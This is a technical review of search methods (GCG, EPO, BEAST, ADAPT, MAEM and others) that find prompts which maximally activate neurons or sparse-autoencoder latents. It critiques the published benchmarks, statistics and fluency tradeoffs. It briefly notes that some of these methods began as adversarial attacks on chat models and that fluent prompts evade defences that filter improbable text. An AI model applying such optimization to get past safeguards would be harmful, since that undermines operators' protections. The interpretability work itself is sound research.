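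Testing every pair of tokens takes too long. A 12-token prompt has 11 pairs of neighbouring positions, and there are 2.5 billion ways to fill each pair from a vocabulary of 50,000. At the speed of Thompson and colleagues' runs, trying them all once would take more than two years. Shortlists of 512 tokens per position would cut this to about two hours, but they come from the gradient at the current prompt, so they may leave out "ophone" while "accord" precedes it. A language model is a better source of pairs, because it gives "ophone" a high probability after "sax".

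A run can also stall without reaching a local optimum, since GCG and EPO test only a sample of the shortlisted swaps. In the GCG runs of Cardoso and colleagues, a 10-token prompt had 5,120 shortlisted swaps in each round, but GCG tested only 32 candidates per round for 50 rounds, or 1,600 in total. Some of the runs they describe as trapped in local minima may just have needed more time.

### Chance and the starting prompt

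The 60 EPO runs on the layer 10 neuron of Pythia-12B differed only in their random seeds, but their maximum activations ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among the more fluent prompts, those with a cross-entropy below 5 nats, Thompson and colleagues found that the best activation in a run ranged from 0 to 8.6. A user who ran the search only once could wrongly conclude that no fluent text activates this neuron.

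The seed determines both the starting prompt and the swaps that the search samples, so these runs don't show which of the two matters more. Cardoso and colleagues separated them with GCG. They took the best and worst of the six starting prompts in their main benchmark, judged by the average final activation of their runs. The best was text written by a language model, and the worst was a string of random tokens. They ran GCG three times from each on 50 latents from the last three layers in their benchmark, favouring latents on which GCG had struggled to match the strongest dataset example.

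Across three runs from the same starting prompt, the median gap between the highest and lowest final activations was 0.20 of the dataset maximum. If the strongest dataset example reaches 50, that is a gap of 10. Only the random choice of swaps can cause this gap. It is probably smaller for typical latents, because Cardoso and colleagues deliberately favoured hard ones.

Starting from the model-written prompt led to a higher activation than starting from random tokens in 62% of configurations. If each latent counts as one configuration, that is 31 out of 50, and the true share could be between about 48% and 74%. The experiment also compares only one model-written prompt with one random prompt, which the team picked because they had done best and worst. The results show that the starting point matters somewhat, but they are weak evidence that model-written text is generally a better place to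 start.

Thompson and colleagues note that searches from different seeds get stuck in very different local minima, which usefully gives the user some variety in the prompts for a feature. They would still prefer methods that explore more and give consistent results.

One suggestion for escaping local optima is to let the search insert and delete tokens. According to Cardoso and colleagues, Thompson and Sklar added both operations to EPO in 2024 for attacks on chat models, along with token swaps that choose the replacement from the model's predictions.

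### Rewriting the prompt with a second model

Graham and colleagues argue that finding text that is both fluent and strongly activating may require changing several tokens together. They therefore interrupt EPO at regular intervals and have another model rewrite the prompts.

Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist sends GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation. GPT-4o is told to write grammatical paraphrases of the strongest prompts, including at least one that closely follows the top prompt and others that try different guesses about what activates the latent. It doesn't receive a description of the latent or any dataset examples, so it has to infer the pattern from the prompts the search has found. EPO then improves the rewritten prompts with one-token swaps. GPT-4o could change "accordion" to "saxophone" in one step, but only if other prompts already contained hints of saxophones.

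**EPO-Inpainting** uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model. Most language models predict each token from the ones before it, whereas LLaDA can fill gaps anywhere in a text using the tokens on both sides. Every 15 rounds, the method does the following:

1. It freezes the quarter of the tokens on which the latent is most active.
2. It freezes each of the other tokens with a probability of 25%, to preserve some of the sentence's structure.
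3. It has LLaDA fill in all the remaining positions.

In a 36-token prompt, this freezes nine tokens for their activation and about seven at random, so LLaDA rewrites about 20 tokens at once.

The weakness of this procedure is that the token on which a latent fires isn't always the one that makes it fire. If a latent is active on "it" only when "saxophone" occurs earlier in the sentence, the method freezes "it" and may overwrite "saxophone". Replacing each token in turn and measuring the effect would identify the cause but would take many more forward passes.

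EPO-Inpainting also needs a separate score for each token. The short-story task has none, which explains why its main results omit the method.

Neither method adds much to the running time. In a run of 150 rounds, which takes about 158 seconds, ten calls to LLaDA add about 6 seconds and three calls to GPT-4o add about 20.

### The ContextBench comparison

Graham and colleagues compared these methods on ContextBench, which they published in June 2025 and revised in 2026. The part that concerns SAE latents contains 205 of them, which the team selected by hand from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They discarded latents that fire on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens, and sorted the rest into three levels on each of three properties:

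- **Density** is the share of tokens on which the latent is active. For the Gemma latents, low means below 0.1% and high means above 0.5%.
- **Vocabulary diversity** is the range of words that activate the latent, from a single word to many related concepts.
- **Locality** is whether the latent fires on single tokens or over longer stretches of text.

This gives 27 combinations, with at least two latents in each. Their sizes vary widely because the team looked for latents that seemed interesting. The combination of medium density, low diversity and firing on single tokens has 21 latents, while several others have only four.

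Each method's result for a latent is its strongest prompt between 3 and 9 nats. The table shows how often one method beat another, first when the searches maximized the highest activation in the prompt and then when they maximized the mean. The intervals, given only for the highest activation, cover 95% of the team's resampled results.

| Comparison | Highest activation | 95% interval | Mean activation |
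|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting beats EPO | 60.0% | 50.5–69.6% | 53.5% |
| EPO-Assist beats EPO | 57.0% | 47.4–66.3% | 48.5% |
| EPO-Inpainting beats EPO-Assist | 56.0% | 46.0–65.7% | 34.7% |

These figures cover only the 102 latents in the Gemma half of the benchmark, and all three EPO methods found acceptable prompts for 101 of them. With so few latents, the evidence that EPO-Inpainting improves on EPO is marginal, and the evidence for EPO-Assist is weaker. The case for EPO-Assist is slightly stronger than the intervals suggest, because EPO won only 38% of the latents in that comparison and the remaining 5% were presumably ties.

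The ranking also depends on the target. When the searches maximized the mean, EPO-Assist did no better than EPO but beat EPO-Inpainting on 64.4% of the latents. Graham and colleagues present the mean as a natural fit for EPO-Inpainting because each token contributes its own share to it, so EPO-Inpainting's weaker result is surprising.

The two variants beat standard EPO on 57% or 60% of latents, which doesn't establish the paper's claim that they Pareto dominate it, meaning that they are better at every level of fluency. About 86% of the prompts from each variant fell within the fluency range, compared with 90% for EPO.

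The variants seem to help most when many different words activate a latent. All the EPO methods reached higher activation ratios on latents with high vocabulary diversity than on those with low diversity, but EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting improved the most. This would make sense if a rewriting model helps mainly by supplying related words that a one-token search would take many rounds to reach. EPO-Inpainting had the highest average in 14 of the 27 combinations, EPO-Assist in nine and standard EPO in three. But 20 of the combinations contain four Gemma latents or fewer, so a single latent can determine which method has the highest average.

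Graham and colleagues report that EPO still often gets stuck, even with restarts.

### Building prompts from the model's own predictions

Another approach builds the prompt from scratch, using the studied model as a source of likely tokens. Cardoso and colleagues describe BEAST, an attack that Sadasivan and colleagues published in 2024, and adapt it to SAE latents. It is a beam search that takes the following steps:

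1. Keep a set of k₁ partial prompts.
2. For each, sample k₂ likely next tokens from the model's predictions and append each of them to a copy of the prompt.
3. Keep the k₁ extended prompts with the highest activations.
4. Repeat until the prompts reach the chosen length.

BEAST needs no gradients, and the forward pass that measures a prompt's activation also gives the predictions for its next token. BEAST handles two-token words well, because the model is likely to predict "ophone" after "sax". But the beam must keep the prompt ending in "sax" for one more step, so a wide beam helps. Cardoso and colleagues used k₁ = 128 and k₂ = 32.

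The disadvantage is that BEAST can't go back and change earlier tokens, so it can end in repetitions such as "foo foo foo".

ADAPT, Cardoso and colleagues' own algorithm, starts with a beam search and then improves the results with swaps. The beam search runs three times in parallel, and each run's prompts form a separate group. Each search can insert tokens in the middle of a prompt as well as at the end. It returns the best prompts from any step, so they can differ in length.

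The main loop then runs for 25 rounds, each using either the gradient or the model's predictions to choose new tokens. Rounds without a gradient take less compute, so ADAPT keeps 20 prompts instead of 10 before each one.

Its selection rule limits competition between groups. Each group is guaranteed two places for its best prompts from the whole run, so the search can't lose a strong prompt the way EPO can. The other places go to the candidates that improve most on their own group's previous best, and no group may take more than twice its share.

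The fluency penalty starts near zero and rises during the run:

λₜ = λₘₐₓ / (1 + exp(−s(t − t_mid)))

Here t is the round, t_mid is the round in which the weight rises fastest, and s sets how sharply it rises. Cardoso and colleagues used a maximum weight of 3. If we assume t_mid = 12 and s = 0.5, the weight is 0.007 at the start, 0.14 in round 6, 1.5 in round 12 and 2.86 in round 18. The search can therefore pass through "saxion" early, while the penalty is small, and only later has to make the prompt readable.

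A separate experiment supports this choice. Cardoso and colleagues added a constant fluency penalty to GCG on the hard latents, with weights from 0.3 to 9, and larger weights led to lower activations. This counts against the possibility they had considered, that a fluency penalty would steer the search away from local optima in gibberish. ADAPT returns the prompt with the highest activation in its final population, so fluency affects which prompts survive but not the final choice among them.

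### The ADAPT benchmark

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG, BEAST and EPO on 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, from layers 3, 7, 11, 17, 21 and 25. They used the same three properties as ContextBench but computed them from Neuronpedia's data:

- Density is the fraction of tokens on which the latent is active.
- Locality is the highest activation in a dataset example divided by the sum of all activations in it, averaged over examples. A passage with the activations 0, 0, 6, 0 scores 1, and one with 2, 2, 2, 2 scores 0.25.
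- Diversity is the number of different tokens on which the latent peaks, divided by the number of examples.

They split the first 1,000 latents of each layer into 27 groups by these scores and sampled equally from each group. (Their text gives four per group, but the total of 81 per layer implies three.) Because the scores are computed, the selection depends less on the researchers' taste than ContextBench's does. It is also broader because it includes early layers, while ContextBench takes its Gemma latents only from layer 15 onwards.

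ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, EPO on 78.6%, and BEAST on 84.0%. With 486 latents, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance doesn't explain these results. ADAPT did at least as well as the other methods in every layer.

GCG beat BEAST on 56.4% of the latents. It was the strongest of the three earlier methods in the first layers, but BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. This supports combining beam search with gradient-based swaps, since each can succeed where the other fails.

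The comparison is less favourable to ADAPT given the budgets. Every method except BEAST used 32 candidates per prompt per round. The table gives the approximate number of candidates each method tested per latent.

| Method | Settings | Candidates tested |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 50 rounds × 6 prompts × 32 | 9,600 |
| EPO | 50 rounds × 6 prompts × 32 | 9,600 |
| BEAST | 10 steps × 128 prompts × 32 | 41,000 |
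| ADAPT | 3 beams × 30 prompts × 32 for 9 steps, then 25 rounds × 10–20 prompts × 32 | 34,000–42,000 |

The figure for ADAPT assumes that each of its three beams holds 30 prompts. If the beams share the 30, the total falls to between 17,000 and 25,000 candidates, still well above GCG's. Beam-search candidates are shorter on average and need no gradient, so the difference in GPU time is smaller. Cardoso and colleagues don't break down their running times by method. The larger number of candidates can't fully explain ADAPT's lead, because BEAST tested about as many and did worse than GCG.

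EPO was at a particular disadvantage. It tested only an eighth as many candidates as in Thompson and colleagues' own runs. The benchmark scored only activation, but EPO used fluency weights from 0.1 to 15, so it spent much of its search on prompts that the benchmark doesn't reward. The algorithm was also slightly modified, with only half of its edits being gradient-based swaps and the rest being insertions, deletions and tokens from the model's predictions.

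The results show that ADAPT is better than short runs of GCG and EPO at finding strongly activating 10-token prompts. They don't show how it compares with full-length runs of EPO, or with EPO on fluent prompts. Plotting activation against GPU time for each method would answer the first question.

It's also unclear which part of ADAPT produces the gain. The follow-up experiments test the reasons behind its design, such as GCG's sensitivity to its starting prompt, instead of removing one component at a time.

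The two benchmarks can't be merged into one ranking. ADAPT's benchmark leaves out EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting, and ContextBench leaves out BEAST and ADAPT. They also differ in prompt length (10 tokens versus 36), in the position where they measure the activation, and in whether they exclude disfluent prompts.

### Newer work in 2026

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) describes a search for text that is hard to translate. The search starts from a real text instead of random tokens, so that each one-token change begins from something grammatical. It keeps 50 versions of the text and generates 64 candidates from each, preferring positions where the gradient is large. Some of the surviving versions are chosen at random from outside the best, which keeps the 50 from becoming near-copies of one text. The same design would work for a feature's activation, though starting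 from real text may tie the search to that text's subject.

A more radical alternative is to train a model to write the text directly, without a search for each feature. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, call such a model a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM). It is a copy of the model under study, in their case Qwen3.6-27B, and it receives a direction as a vector added to its own residual stream at a placeholder token.

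The MAEM first trains on 8 million pairs of a direction and a matching text. In a second stage, which used about 4.9 million texts, it writes eight texts for each direction, and the original model processes them. The reward is the highest cosine similarity between the direction and the original model's activations over the last 16 tokens. Because the reward applies to whole texts, the MAEM can learn to make coordinated changes that a search that changes one token at a time would miss.

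De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared how well the MAEM, GCG and EPO write text that reproduces a whole activation vector. They tested 64 vectors from web documents, and a score of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Method | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| GCG, one 32-token prompt | 0.39 |
| EPO, one 32-token prompt | 0.40 |
| MAEM, average single text | 0.75 |
| MAEM, best of 8 texts | 0.81 |

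GCG took 82 times as much GPU time per vector as generating 64 texts with the MAEM, and EPO took 280 times as much. These figures leave out the GPU time for training the MAEM, which only makes sense for someone who wants to study many directions in the same model.

The searches were at a disadvantage here too, because each started from random tokens and produced a single prompt. The GCG experiments on starting prompts suggest that both choices hurt. Starting GCG from a MAEM's text would be more informative, since it would show whether one-token swaps can still improve on it. The target also differs from a single SAE latent. A vector from a real document reflects everything the model has computed about the text so far, and gibberish that strongly activates one latent can be far from that vector in every other respect.

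On SAE latents, the MAEM has failures that resemble a search getting stuck. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested it on 512 latents not seen in training. For 6.5% of them, none of the MAEM's 64 texts activated the latent. Failures were concentrated among rare latents and among those that respond to a text's layout. The MAEM failed on 29% of the latents for lists and tables and 0.1% of those for topics. Its texts for a single latent also tend to be alike. On a measure that counts distinct texts, eight samples from the MAEM scored 2.2, compared with 2.9 for eight dataset examples. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which favours the single best match and gives no credit for variety.

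## The tradeoff between activation and fluency

The prompts that activate a feature most are rarely ones that people would write, so even a search that never got stuck would involve a tradeoff between activation and fluency. EPO returns the Pareto frontier, the prompts for which the search found no other prompt that is both more fluent and more activating. This postpones the choice until after the search, when the fluency weight λ determines which of these prompts has the highest score.

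### One neuron's frontier

Thompson and colleagues published the frontier from a single run on neuron 0 in layer 2 of Pythia-12B. The cross-entropies below are the natural logarithms of their perplexities.

| No. | Prompt | Activation | Perplexity | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting | −0.05 | 42 | 3.75 |
| 2 | HRC) and other discoursing organizations. In Chap | 2.54 | 79 | 4.37 |
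| 3 | HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap | 2.59 | 82 | 4.40 |
| 4 | HRC) and other discoursing agencies". In | 3.93 | 263 | 5.57 |
| 5 | HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In | 4.71 | 549 | 6.31 |
| 6 | Record Company) and other discoursing folkspackage.[^ | 5.89 | 2,057 | 7.63 |
| 7 | Record Company) recwith discoursing pleapackage][^ | 6.22 | 9,698 | 9.18 |
| 8 | OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent | 6.71 | 156,520 | 11.96 |

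Prompt 1 is nearly a normal sentence, but it doesn't activate the neuron. Prompts 2 to 4 keep its opening and change the ending. From these, a reader could still guess that the neuron has something to do with a new sentence starting with "In". In prompt 5, two words run together. Prompts 6 and 7 end in what looks like footnote markup, and prompt 8 has no grammatical structure.

A prompt's score is its activation minus λ times its cross-entropy. The next table gives the scores for four values of λ, with the highest score for each value in bold.

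| No. | λ = 10 | λ = 3 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **−37.51** | −11.29 | −3.80 | −0.42 |
| 2 | −41.17 | **−10.57** | −1.83 | 2.10 |
| 3 | −41.43 | −10.62 | −1.81 | 2.15 |
| 4 | −51.77 | −12.78 | −1.64 | 3.37 |
| 5 | −58.38 | −14.22 | **−1.60** | 4.08 |
| 6 | −70.40 | −17.00 | −1.74 | 5.13 |
| 7 | −85.58 | −21.32 | −2.96 | 5.30 |
| 8 | −112.90 | −29.17 | −5.25 | **5.51** |

λ works like a price. Moving from prompt 1 to prompt 2 raises the activation by 2.59 and the cross-entropy by 0.62 nats, a gain of about 4.1 units of activation per nat. Any λ above 4.1 makes that move too expensive, so prompt 1 wins. The later steps gain about 1.6, 1.15, 1.06, 0.89, 0.21 and 0.18 units per nat, so prompt 2 wins when λ is between 1.6 and 4.1, prompt 3 when it is between 1.15 and 1.6, and so on. Below 0.18, prompt 8 wins.

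The activation gained per nat drops sharply after prompt 6. Activation rises by 5.94 units over the first six prompts for 3.9 nats, but by only 0.82 units over the last two for another 4.3 nats. For this neuron, there is little reason to accept text less fluent than prompt 6 unless one wants the maximum activation for its own sake.

The weights (λ) that EPO used in this run ranged from 0.10 to 10. The two largest, 5.18 and 10, both select prompt 1, so a quarter of the final places go to text that doesn't activate the neuron. No weight in the set selects prompt 4 or prompt 5, because both need a λ between 0.89 and 1.15 and the set has none between 0.72 and 1.39. Users can fix this without another search by saving the prompts and rescoring them under more weights.

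A frontier from one run also understates what is possible, since another run may find prompts that dominate every point on it. For the "example" neuron in layer 10, Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times. The strongest prompt they list has an activation of 10.16 at a cross-entropy of 8.16 nats, but the phrase ending in "so for example" reaches 7.34, or 72% of that maximum, at only 3.48 nats. In the single run on the layer 2 neuron, the best prompt under 6 nats reaches 59% of the maximum. This difference may be due partly to the neurons and partly to the 59 extra runs. For random directions in the residual stream, accepting a somewhat weaker match brought the prompts' cross-entropies close to those of ordinary text.

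### Prompts that no weight selects

A weighted sum can miss prompts that are on the frontier. Suppose a search has found three prompts:

| Prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −5.5 |
| C | 8 | 6.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | −6.0 |

B is on the frontier because it activates the feature more than A and is more fluent than C. But it scores higher than A only if λ is below 0.75 and higher than C only if λ is above 1.25, so no weight gives it the highest score. On a chart of activation against cross-entropy, B lies below the straight line from A to C, and a weighted sum can only select points on the upper edge of the set's convex hull.

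Optimization researchers call a frontier point "supported" if a weighted sum of the objectives can select it. The term needs some care with prompts because choosing tokens is a combinatorial problem, and definitions of "supported" that agree for linear problems can disagree for combinatorial ones. *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) gives an example.

If a user accepts text up to 6 nats, B is the best of the three prompts, with an activation 75% higher than A's. But EPO would never include B in the population, so it would never search for improvements to it.

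The user has two easy remedies. One is to save every prompt that the search evaluates and, at the end, take the most activating one below a cross-entropy limit. The other is Cardoso and colleagues' optional threshold penalty, which applies only to cross-entropy above a chosen level. With a threshold of 6 nats and λ = 1.5, A scores 2, B scores 3.5 and C scores 6 − 1.5 × 2 = 3, so B ranks first.

Thompson and colleagues' published frontiers probably leave out prompts like B. Their lists for six neurons contain 45 prompts, and each prompt scores highest on its list at some weight. On every list, each step towards higher activation adds less activation per nat than the step before. A complete list of undominated prompts would be unlikely to show this pattern for all six neurons. The team probably built the lists by scoring prompts under many closely spaced weights. If so, the search may have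 found prompts like B that the lists omit.

### Why GCG and EPO trade places

Two benchmarks give seemingly conflicting results on whether EPO's attention to fluency is an advantage. In ContextBench, Graham and colleagues found that EPO reached a higher activation than GCG on 92.4% of latents (95% interval 86.2% to 97.5%). In ADAPT, Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of latents.

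ContextBench and the ADAPT benchmark differ most visibly in which prompts they count as results. ContextBench discards every prompt outside the range of 3 to 9 nats, while ADAPT compares activations whatever the text looks like. The ContextBench filter removes 59% of GCG's prompts but only 10% of EPO's, and it left GCG with no acceptable prompt on 22 of the 102 Gemma latents.

ContextBench's 92.4% win rate for EPO seems to exclude the latents on which GCG produced nothing acceptable. The published percentages fit a comparison on 79 latents, with 73 wins for EPO, five for GCG and one tie. Counting the excluded latents as wins for EPO would raise the figure to about 94%.

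The fluency range can't be the whole explanation, because EPO's average activation in ContextBench was well above GCG's even before any filtering. EPO also had an advantage in the win rate, which compares the best prompt from each method, because it had more prompts to choose from. Both methods started three runs per latent, but each EPO run can return several prompts and each GCG run returned one. EPO produced 838 prompts in total, about eight per latent, and GCG produced 306, about three per latent.

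In the ADAPT benchmark, GCG had this advantage because Cardoso and colleagues kept the best of its six independent prompts. They liken EPO, which has one shared population, to a single GCG run that uses extra compute to explore more fluent versions of its prompt.

A result from ContextBench fits this explanation. When the searches maximized the mean activation over the prompt instead of the highest activation, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, although Graham and colleagues applied the same fluency range. In that experiment, GCG had produced 2,391 prompts and EPO had produced 1,196. The change of target may also have contributed, because a prompt can raise its mean by repeating activating tokens.

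Neither headline figure measures the effect of the fluency penalty, because the algorithms, the number of independent attempts and the rules for accepting prompts all differ in each comparison. A more informative comparison would give both methods the same number of candidates and independent starts, then report the best activation with and without a limit on cross-entropy.

### The case for fluent prompts

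People who add a fluency penalty usually want to understand the feature, so they accept lower activation in exchange for fluent text. Thompson and colleagues argue that fluent text is a tiny part of the space of possible prompts, so nothing steers a search that only maximizes activation toward it. They leave the choice of λ to the reader because the prompts are meant for people to read.

Graham and colleagues expect fluent prompts to be more likely to occur when people use a model, to be harder to detect, to reveal more about the mechanisms behind a feature, and to represent more general patterns.

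The claim about likelihood is partly true by definition, since cross-entropy is the model's own estimate of how improbable a text is. But any particular prompt is unlikely (an average 12-token text, at 3.7 nats per token, has a probability of about 5 in 10²⁰), so a fluent prompt can only illustrate the kind of text that activates a feature in use. Cross-entropy is an imperfect measure of whether a prompt resembles text people actually write. "Select Correspond with Source (For exampl," activates the layer 10 neuron at 8.06, and people do mistype "example", but its cross-entropy of 6.85 nats is above Thompson and colleagues' own limit for ordinary text. A strict fluency limit would have removed the prompts behind some of the team's more interesting findings about this neuron.

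Attackers benefit from text that is hard to detect, because some defences block improbable text. Cardoso and colleagues point out that a researcher trying to interpret a latent faces no such filter.

The remaining claim, that fluent prompts are more revealing, matters most for interpretation. Graham and colleagues state it as an assumption. ContextBench measures how strongly a prompt activates a latent and how predictable its text is, but not whether a reader learns more from a fluent prompt than from a disfluent one.

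Cardoso and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a search on a latent doesn't need an extra constraint to be specific. An attack on a model's behaviour can succeed in several ways, such as by suppressing refusal or capturing the model's attention, so an odd prompt may reveal little about any one mechanism. A search on a latent, however, targets the exact place in the network that should respond.

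This argument is weaker than it looks, because naming the latent specifies which activation to maximize but not how the text should raise it. Interference from unrelated features can also raise the latent's activation, and the objective does not exclude this. Whether it happens often enough to confuse readers is an empirical question, and Cardoso and colleagues ran two experiments on the role of fluency.

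### Does the penalty help the search?

In the first experiment, Cardoso and colleagues added a constant penalty to GCG on 50 hard latents, with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Activations fell as the weight rose. A penalty can't raise the highest activation that a prompt can reach, so it could only have helped by making the search work better. There was plenty of room for that on latents where ordinary GCG did badly. Because the algorithm stayed the same and only the penalty changed, this is much cleaner evidence than the comparisons between GCG and EPO.

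The experiment doesn't rule out every kind of fluency penalty, because it kept the penalty's weight constant from the first round, when the prompt was furthest from a good one. ADAPT's own penalty stays close to zero during the early rounds, and Cardoso and colleagues note that the experiment doesn't directly apply to it.

### Does the penalty help readers?

In the second experiment, three human raters, one of them an author of the paper, judged prompts for 60 latents. These were the same 50 hard latents plus 10 more with an activation ratio above 1, which the team added to see whether strongly activating prompts are easy to interpret. For each latent, the raters saw three prompts in random order, one from GCG, one from GCG with a penalty of λ = 1, and one from ADAPT.

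They also saw an explanation of the latent, its strongest dataset examples with the activating tokens highlighted, and the three most likely next tokens for each prompt. The next tokens help with latents whose main role is to make the model produce a certain word. The authors wrote the explanations themselves, because dataset examples alone don't always make a latent's pattern clear. The raters used this scale:

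| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No discernible pattern |
| 2 | Roughly the right subject area, but otherwise uninterpretable |
| 3 | Pattern understandable with the context, but not from the prompt alone |
| 4 | Pattern clearly present, but different from the examples (in another language, for instance) |
| 5 | Pattern obvious and a close match to the examples |

Agreement between the raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. By a common rule of thumb, even tentative conclusions require an alpha of at least 0.667.

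For GCG without a penalty, prompts with higher activation received higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.645. Nearly all prompts with an activation ratio above 1 were interpretable, but below that level the relationship between activation and ratings was less clear.

Adding the penalty didn't significantly change the ratings. Their distribution narrowed slightly but didn't shift towards higher scores. ADAPT's prompts were rated significantly higher than GCG's (p < 10⁻⁸). Cardoso and colleagues call these ratings the most compelling evidence for ADAPT's design.

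That p-value is probably too small. The test statistic was 4,459.5, but the maximum for a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on 60 pairs is 1,830. The test must have counted more than one observation per latent, probably by treating the three raters' scores separately. Those scores aren't independent, because the raters judged the same prompts. ADAPT's lead may well be real, but the evidence for it comes from at most 60 latents.

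The correlation between activation and ratings is across different latents, so it doesn't show that, for a given latent, the more activating of two prompts is easier to understand. On the frontier of the layer 2 neuron, the opposite seems to be true. An easy latent can produce both high activation and a clear pattern. If a latent responds to one common word, for example, the search finds the word quickly and any reader recognizes it. The 10 extra latents, selected for high activation, probably strengthen the correlation by widening the range of activations.

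At λ = 1, the penalty may have been too small to matter. It applies to the raw activation, which typically peaks much higher in the later layers, where the 50 hard latents came from. For a latent that reaches 100, lowering the cross-entropy from 10 nats to 4 improves the objective by only 6 units, or 6% of the activation. The search would accept almost any gibberish that raised the activation by more than that. The team reports the activations and ratings of the penalized prompts but not their cross-entropies, so the null result could mean either that fluent prompts are no easier to interpret or that the penalized prompts were hardly more fluent. Larger weights, scaled to each latent's activation, might work better, but the raters judged no prompts produced that way.

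The rating scale also limits what the study can show. Raters knew what each latent responds to before they judged its prompts, so they only had to recognize the pattern. Readable text might help more when someone has to work out what an unlabelled latent responds to. Only prompts that match the dataset examples can get a 5, so a prompt that shows the latent responding to something the corpus missed gets a 4 at best, even though finding such prompts is one of the main reasons to run such a search.

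A fairer test would use several prompts per latent, taken from different points on its frontier and all produced by the same search. Readers would see only the prompts and predict which ordinary sentences activate the latent. If the fluent prompts led to better predictions at the same activation, that would support Graham and colleagues' claim. Comparing prompts for the same latent would also remove the effect of some latents being easier than others.

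### Starting from readable text

One alternative to a larger penalty is to start the search from text that already makes sense. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) used EPO to find short prompts that push a model's internal state away from an unwanted trait, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes. They computed a direction for each trait and rewarded prompts whose activations pointed the opposite way. They appended each candidate to a changing batch of the task's training questions, so the prompt had to work in many contexts.

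Although Saini and colleagues include EPO's fluency penalty in their objective, their most effective prompts were often fragmented, incoherent or in several languages at once. One of the most effective for making Llama 3.1 8B hallucinate less was "Ikea Good Donation show indicators -> namely suicides". They therefore treat cross-entropy only as a measure of how far a prompt is from the model's training text, not how readable it is to people, and they list the tradeoff between fluency and effectiveness as a limitation of their method.

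Starting the search from a natural phrase instead of random tokens made the results easier to read. For example, "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully." became "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", and the error rate on a test for agreeing with the user fell from 71.15% to 51.72%. On this test, 50% means that the model neither favours nor opposes the user's opinion.

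Saini and colleagues say that starting the search from readable text doesn't significantly reduce effectiveness, but their figures suggest some loss. Four seed phrases with initial error rates of 69% to 72% led to prompts with error rates of 51.7% to 59.4%. The initial rates are close to the 72.5% error rate of Llama 3.1 8B with no added prompt on the test for agreeing with the user. On that test, searches from random tokens reached about 49.9%. If the four examples come from that model and test, readable starts left the error rate about 1.6 to 9.2 percentage points further from neutral than random starts did.

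## What optimized prompts show that dataset examples do not

An optimized prompt is worth its compute only if it adds something to the passages that a corpus scan returns. People who say that dataset examples "miss" something may mean any of these:

- some text activates the feature more strongly than anything in the corpus sample;
- the feature responds to a kind of input that the top passages don't contain, such as a misspelling;
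- the description that someone wrote after reading the passages is wrong or too narrow;
- the model behaves in a way that matters in use and that the passages don't reveal.

The evidence gets thinner from the top of this list to the bottom.

### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues made their most detailed comparison on neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. They compared the prompts from their 60 EPO runs with the 64 passages that activated the neuron most in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4 nats, which is normal for 12 tokens of real text, the optimized prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than the corpus passages did, and less fluent prompts activated it even more.

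So some fluent text activates this neuron more strongly than anything in a large corpus. But finding it took 60 runs with widely varying results, so a single run could easily have done worse than the corpus scan.

The runs also produced many kinds of trigger. The table gives the endings of nine of the 14 prompts that Thompson and colleagues list for the neuron.

| Ending of the prompt | Cross-entropy (nats) | Activation |
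|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| "(ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| "Exsample" | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| "(so if" | 4.95 | 6.52 |
| "(For exampl," | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| "for EX'd example" | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| "(so for example" | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| "%). example," | 8.16 | 10.16 |
| "(* ejemplo" | 9.66 | 7.64 |

The neuron responds to the Spanish word "ejemplo" as well as to English phrases and misspellings. It also responds to doubled phrases such as "ie for example", which Thompson and colleagues argue a dataset scan would almost never find.

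But the two strongest prompts on their list end in ordinary phrases, not combinations, and "(ie example, if" activates the neuron less than a plain "so for example" of similar fluency. The two prompts that end in "so for example" differ by 2.8 units, so the words before the phrase matter a lot. Four of the 14 prompts, including the two strongest, contain "percent", "percentage" or "%". Perhaps the neuron responds most to examples in passages about numbers. Thompson and colleagues don't discuss this, but comparing a few pairs of ordinary sentences, with and without a percentage, would test it.

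"Exmaple" is their best-known find, though the list gives no activation for it. They say that finding it in a corpus would take a large scan, but their own scan probably included it. If "example" is one token in 5,000, it occurs 100,000 times in 500 million tokens, and if one writer in a thousand swaps the two letters, the corpus contains about 100 cases of "exmaple". None of them will appear in the top 64 passages if correctly spelled phrases activate the neuron slightly more. Anyone who already suspected the typo could still search the corpus for it directly, but it was the optimization that suggested looking for it.

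Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that dataset examples could have provided many of these insights. They also note that "example" describes only the neuron's highest activations, because many unrelated prompts produce activations up to about 5. The activation of 5.04 on "Exsample" is therefore very weak evidence of what the neuron represents.

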